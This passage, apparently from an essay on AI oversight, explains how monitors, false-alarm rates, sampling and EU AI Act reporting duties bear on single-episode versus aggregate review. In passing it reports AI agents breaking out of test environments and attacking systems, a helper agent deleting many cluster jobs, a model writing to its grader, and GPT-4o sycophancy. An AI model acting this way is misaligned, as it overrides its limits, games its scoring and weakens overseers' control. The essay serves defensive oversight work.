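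Judging single episodes also requires stored records, unless the agent is judged while it is still running. Anthropic found the four break-ins only because it had kept the transcripts. In another incident, an employee whose AI use nobody was logging gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster, and one of its helper agents deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. The privacy argument therefore supports checking each action as it happens rather than reading transcripts afterward, whether one at a time or together.

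Some joint review of episodes requires little data. For example, a company can enforce a limit on refunds per user by keeping only a running total for each account. It has to keep more data when it doesn't know in advance what pattern it is looking for, as when it searches for misuse campaigns.

### Ten thousand alerts

The main cost of judging single episodes is the number of judgments. Suppose 100 of 10 million episodes are harmful, and a monitor flags 90% of the harmful ones and 0.1% of the others. It flags 90 harmful episodes and about 10,000 harmless ones, so

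share of alerts that are real = 90 / (90 + 10,000) ≈ 0.9%

At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, about 111 alerts are false for every real one. That rate is optimistic. The classifier in Claude Code had a false-alarm rate of 0.4% on individual tool calls, and at that rate only about 0.2% of alerts would be real. For half of the alerts to be real, the monitor could wrongly flag only about 1 in 111,000 harmless episodes.

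People can't review 10,090 alerts by hand. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic's monitoring of its internal traffic sends researchers about 50 records a week for manual review. At that pace, reviewing the alerts would take almost four years.

A second monitor that checks the first one's alerts can shorten the queue. If it has the same error rates and its mistakes are independent of the first monitor's, it keeps 81 harmful episodes and about 10 harmless ones, so 89% of the remaining alerts are real. But two monitors that run on the same model tend to make the same mistakes, and in that case the second removes far fewer false alarms.

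Anthropic met this problem on a larger scale when it searched for more break-ins. A first scan of about 481 million transcripts looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million. Claude then reviewed those and found the same four incidents but no others as severe. The four incidents comprised seven runs, or about one in 69 million transcripts. Many harmless runs use the internet and were correctly flagged, so a search for rare harm can require a great deal of reading. Anthropic had first tried a quicker search of about 141,000 transcripts, which missed the set that contained the fourth incident.

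Frequent false alarms can also make reviewers careless. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that human reviewers sometimes dismissed warnings about flawed training tasks as false positives, so those tasks stayed in use longer than they should have. If 111 of every 112 alerts are false, a reviewer who dismisses all of them without reading them is right 99% of the time.

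Companies can reduce the cost by reading only a sample, but sampling weakens the argument from severity. ai.rud.is reports that the cybersecurity incidents behind Anthropic's higher risk rating all happened in a category of traffic that its monitors sampled at 0.2%. At that rate, a harmful act that takes a single exchange would go unread 499 times in 500, so an overseer who worries about one catastrophic act has to check everything that could cause it.

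### Serious incidents and systemic risks in EU law

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, uses both single episodes and aggregate behavior to judge AI systems. A single event can qualify as a "serious incident" under the Act, however many other episodes went well. The term covers any incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

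Under the Act, a "systemic risk" is a property of a model rather than an event, and it can exist before anything has gone wrong. The risk must come from the most advanced capabilities of general-purpose models and be able to spread at scale through the products and services that use the model. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the model reaches so many people or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

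The two definitions lead to different duties. Since August 2025, the Act has required developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk and to report serious incidents. For high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, the text adopted in 2024 gives a provider at most 15 days to report a serious incident after learning of it, 10 if someone may have died because of it, and 2 if it disrupted critical infrastructure. The two-day limit also applies to a "widespread infringement", which harms the collective interests of people in several EU countries, so breadth as well as severity can shorten the deadline.

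The law can treat something as one incident even when no single episode shows it. For example, if a hiring agent unlawfully rejects women more often than men, this could be a serious incident because it breaches rules that protect fundamental rights. But a provider might be able to prove it only by comparing thousands of decisions.

### Matching the unit to the decision

How much evidence an overseer needs depends on what they will do with it. Let p be the probability that an alert is real, H the harm that acting on it would prevent, and C the cost of acting on a false alarm. Acting does more good than harm on average if

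p × H > (1 − p) × C

With the monitor above, p is about 0.9%, so H has to be more than 111 times C. If a false alarm only delays a user's refund at a cost of $1, holding the payment is worthwhile whenever a real case would cost more than about $111. If the company suspends the account instead, and an innocent user loses $500 of work, the suspension is worthwhile only if a real case would cost more than about $56,000. The same alert can therefore justify blocking an action but not suspending an account. Fairness may rule out the suspension regardless of this calculation.

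| Decision | What the overseer needs to know | Suitable evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Block an action | Whether this action could do serious harm | The episode so far |
| Suspend an account | Whether this user did something wrong | One confirmed serious episode, or the user's own history |
| Change a configuration | Whether the fault comes from the setting | Rates with and without it, or a test with a known answer |
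| Retrain a model | What the model tends to do, and what taught it to | Many tasks and repeated runs |
| Withdraw a model | Whether the alternative is safer | The severity and rates of failures in both versions |

A system that blocks actions has to judge the current episode because it must decide before the outcome is known. After the break-ins, Anthropic built a classifier to detect attempts to probe or escape a test environment. When it flags one, it stops the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. An unnecessary stop wastes one test run, so Anthropic can tolerate many false alarms. Stopping a customer's work does more harm, so the threshold there should be higher.

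Configuration faults may leave no trace in any transcript. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic ran about 133 million exchanges with outside contractors without the classifiers that block help with biological weapons. The setting that switched off the classifiers also stopped any record of what they would have flagged. A harmless conversation looks the same with the classifiers on or off, so a reviewer could have read thousands without suspecting anything. A count of flags would have been more revealing, because zero in 133 million exchanges is hard to believe. A model that later reviewed the stored conversations for Anthropic flagged 62 that did not come from deliberate safety testing, though none turned out to be concerning misuse.

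An overseer can design a single episode to reveal such a fault. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* recommends regularly sending a filter inputs that it should catch. If a planted request for dangerous instructions gets through, the company knows that something is wrong without having to measure a failure rate.

Retraining a model requires evidence of a habit and its source. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that a model in training was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even when the task mentioned no reviewer. One note would have been a curiosity, but notes across unrelated tasks suggested that the model had learned to write for whoever was scoring it. The company discarded three days of training, changed the tasks and resumed from an earlier version. In April it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and flagged over 10% of them for faults such as rewarding cheating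 or being impossible to complete.

To test whether such faults cause wider misconduct, Anthropic trained a model on 80 tasks that agents could complete by cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems. Before this training, the same model did not misbehave to the same degree. This comparison is stronger evidence for fixing the tasks than any number of bad transcripts from the finished model, because transcripts rarely show what in training caused the behavior.

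Withdrawing a model affects everyone who uses it, so the overseer also has to consider what they will use instead. If the only alternative makes dangerous mistakes more often, withdrawing a flawed model can increase the total harm. OpenAI could restore the old GPT-4o within days because it knew how that version behaved. A temporary halt requires less evidence than a withdrawal. After its first incidents, Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models until it had new safeguards. Three severe cases were enough to justify the pause, although they could not show how often the models would attack real systems.

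### Letting totals choose what to read

An overseer can use aggregate signals to decide which single episodes to read carefully. Suppose complaints rise sharply at one customer, whose 10,000 episodes, out of the deployment's 10 million, include 50 of the 100 harmful ones. The monitor described earlier would flag 45 of the 50, along with about 10 of the customer's 9,950 harmless episodes. About 82% of these alerts would be real, compared with 0.9% for the whole deployment, because harm is 500 times as common at this customer and the monitor is equally accurate in both cases.

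A reviewer could read all 55 flagged transcripts in a few days. The transcripts might show that the agent pays impostors after a certain tool fails. The company could then count how often that tool fails for other customers and look for the same mistake there.

This search would miss the other 50 harmful episodes, which are scattered among almost 10 million others and don't noticeably increase any one customer's complaints. An overseer who reads episodes only where the totals look bad also won't find out if the totals measure the wrong thing. Overseers therefore have to read some episodes at random, and monitors still have to check every action that could do irreversible harm.

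People who read single episodes also need the power to act on what they find when aggregate metrics disagree. OpenAI's testers sensed a problem before the GPT-4o release, but the company gave more weight to the metrics. It has since committed to blocking a release based on such judgments, even when user tests look good, and to adding tests for sycophancy so that it can measure the problem.
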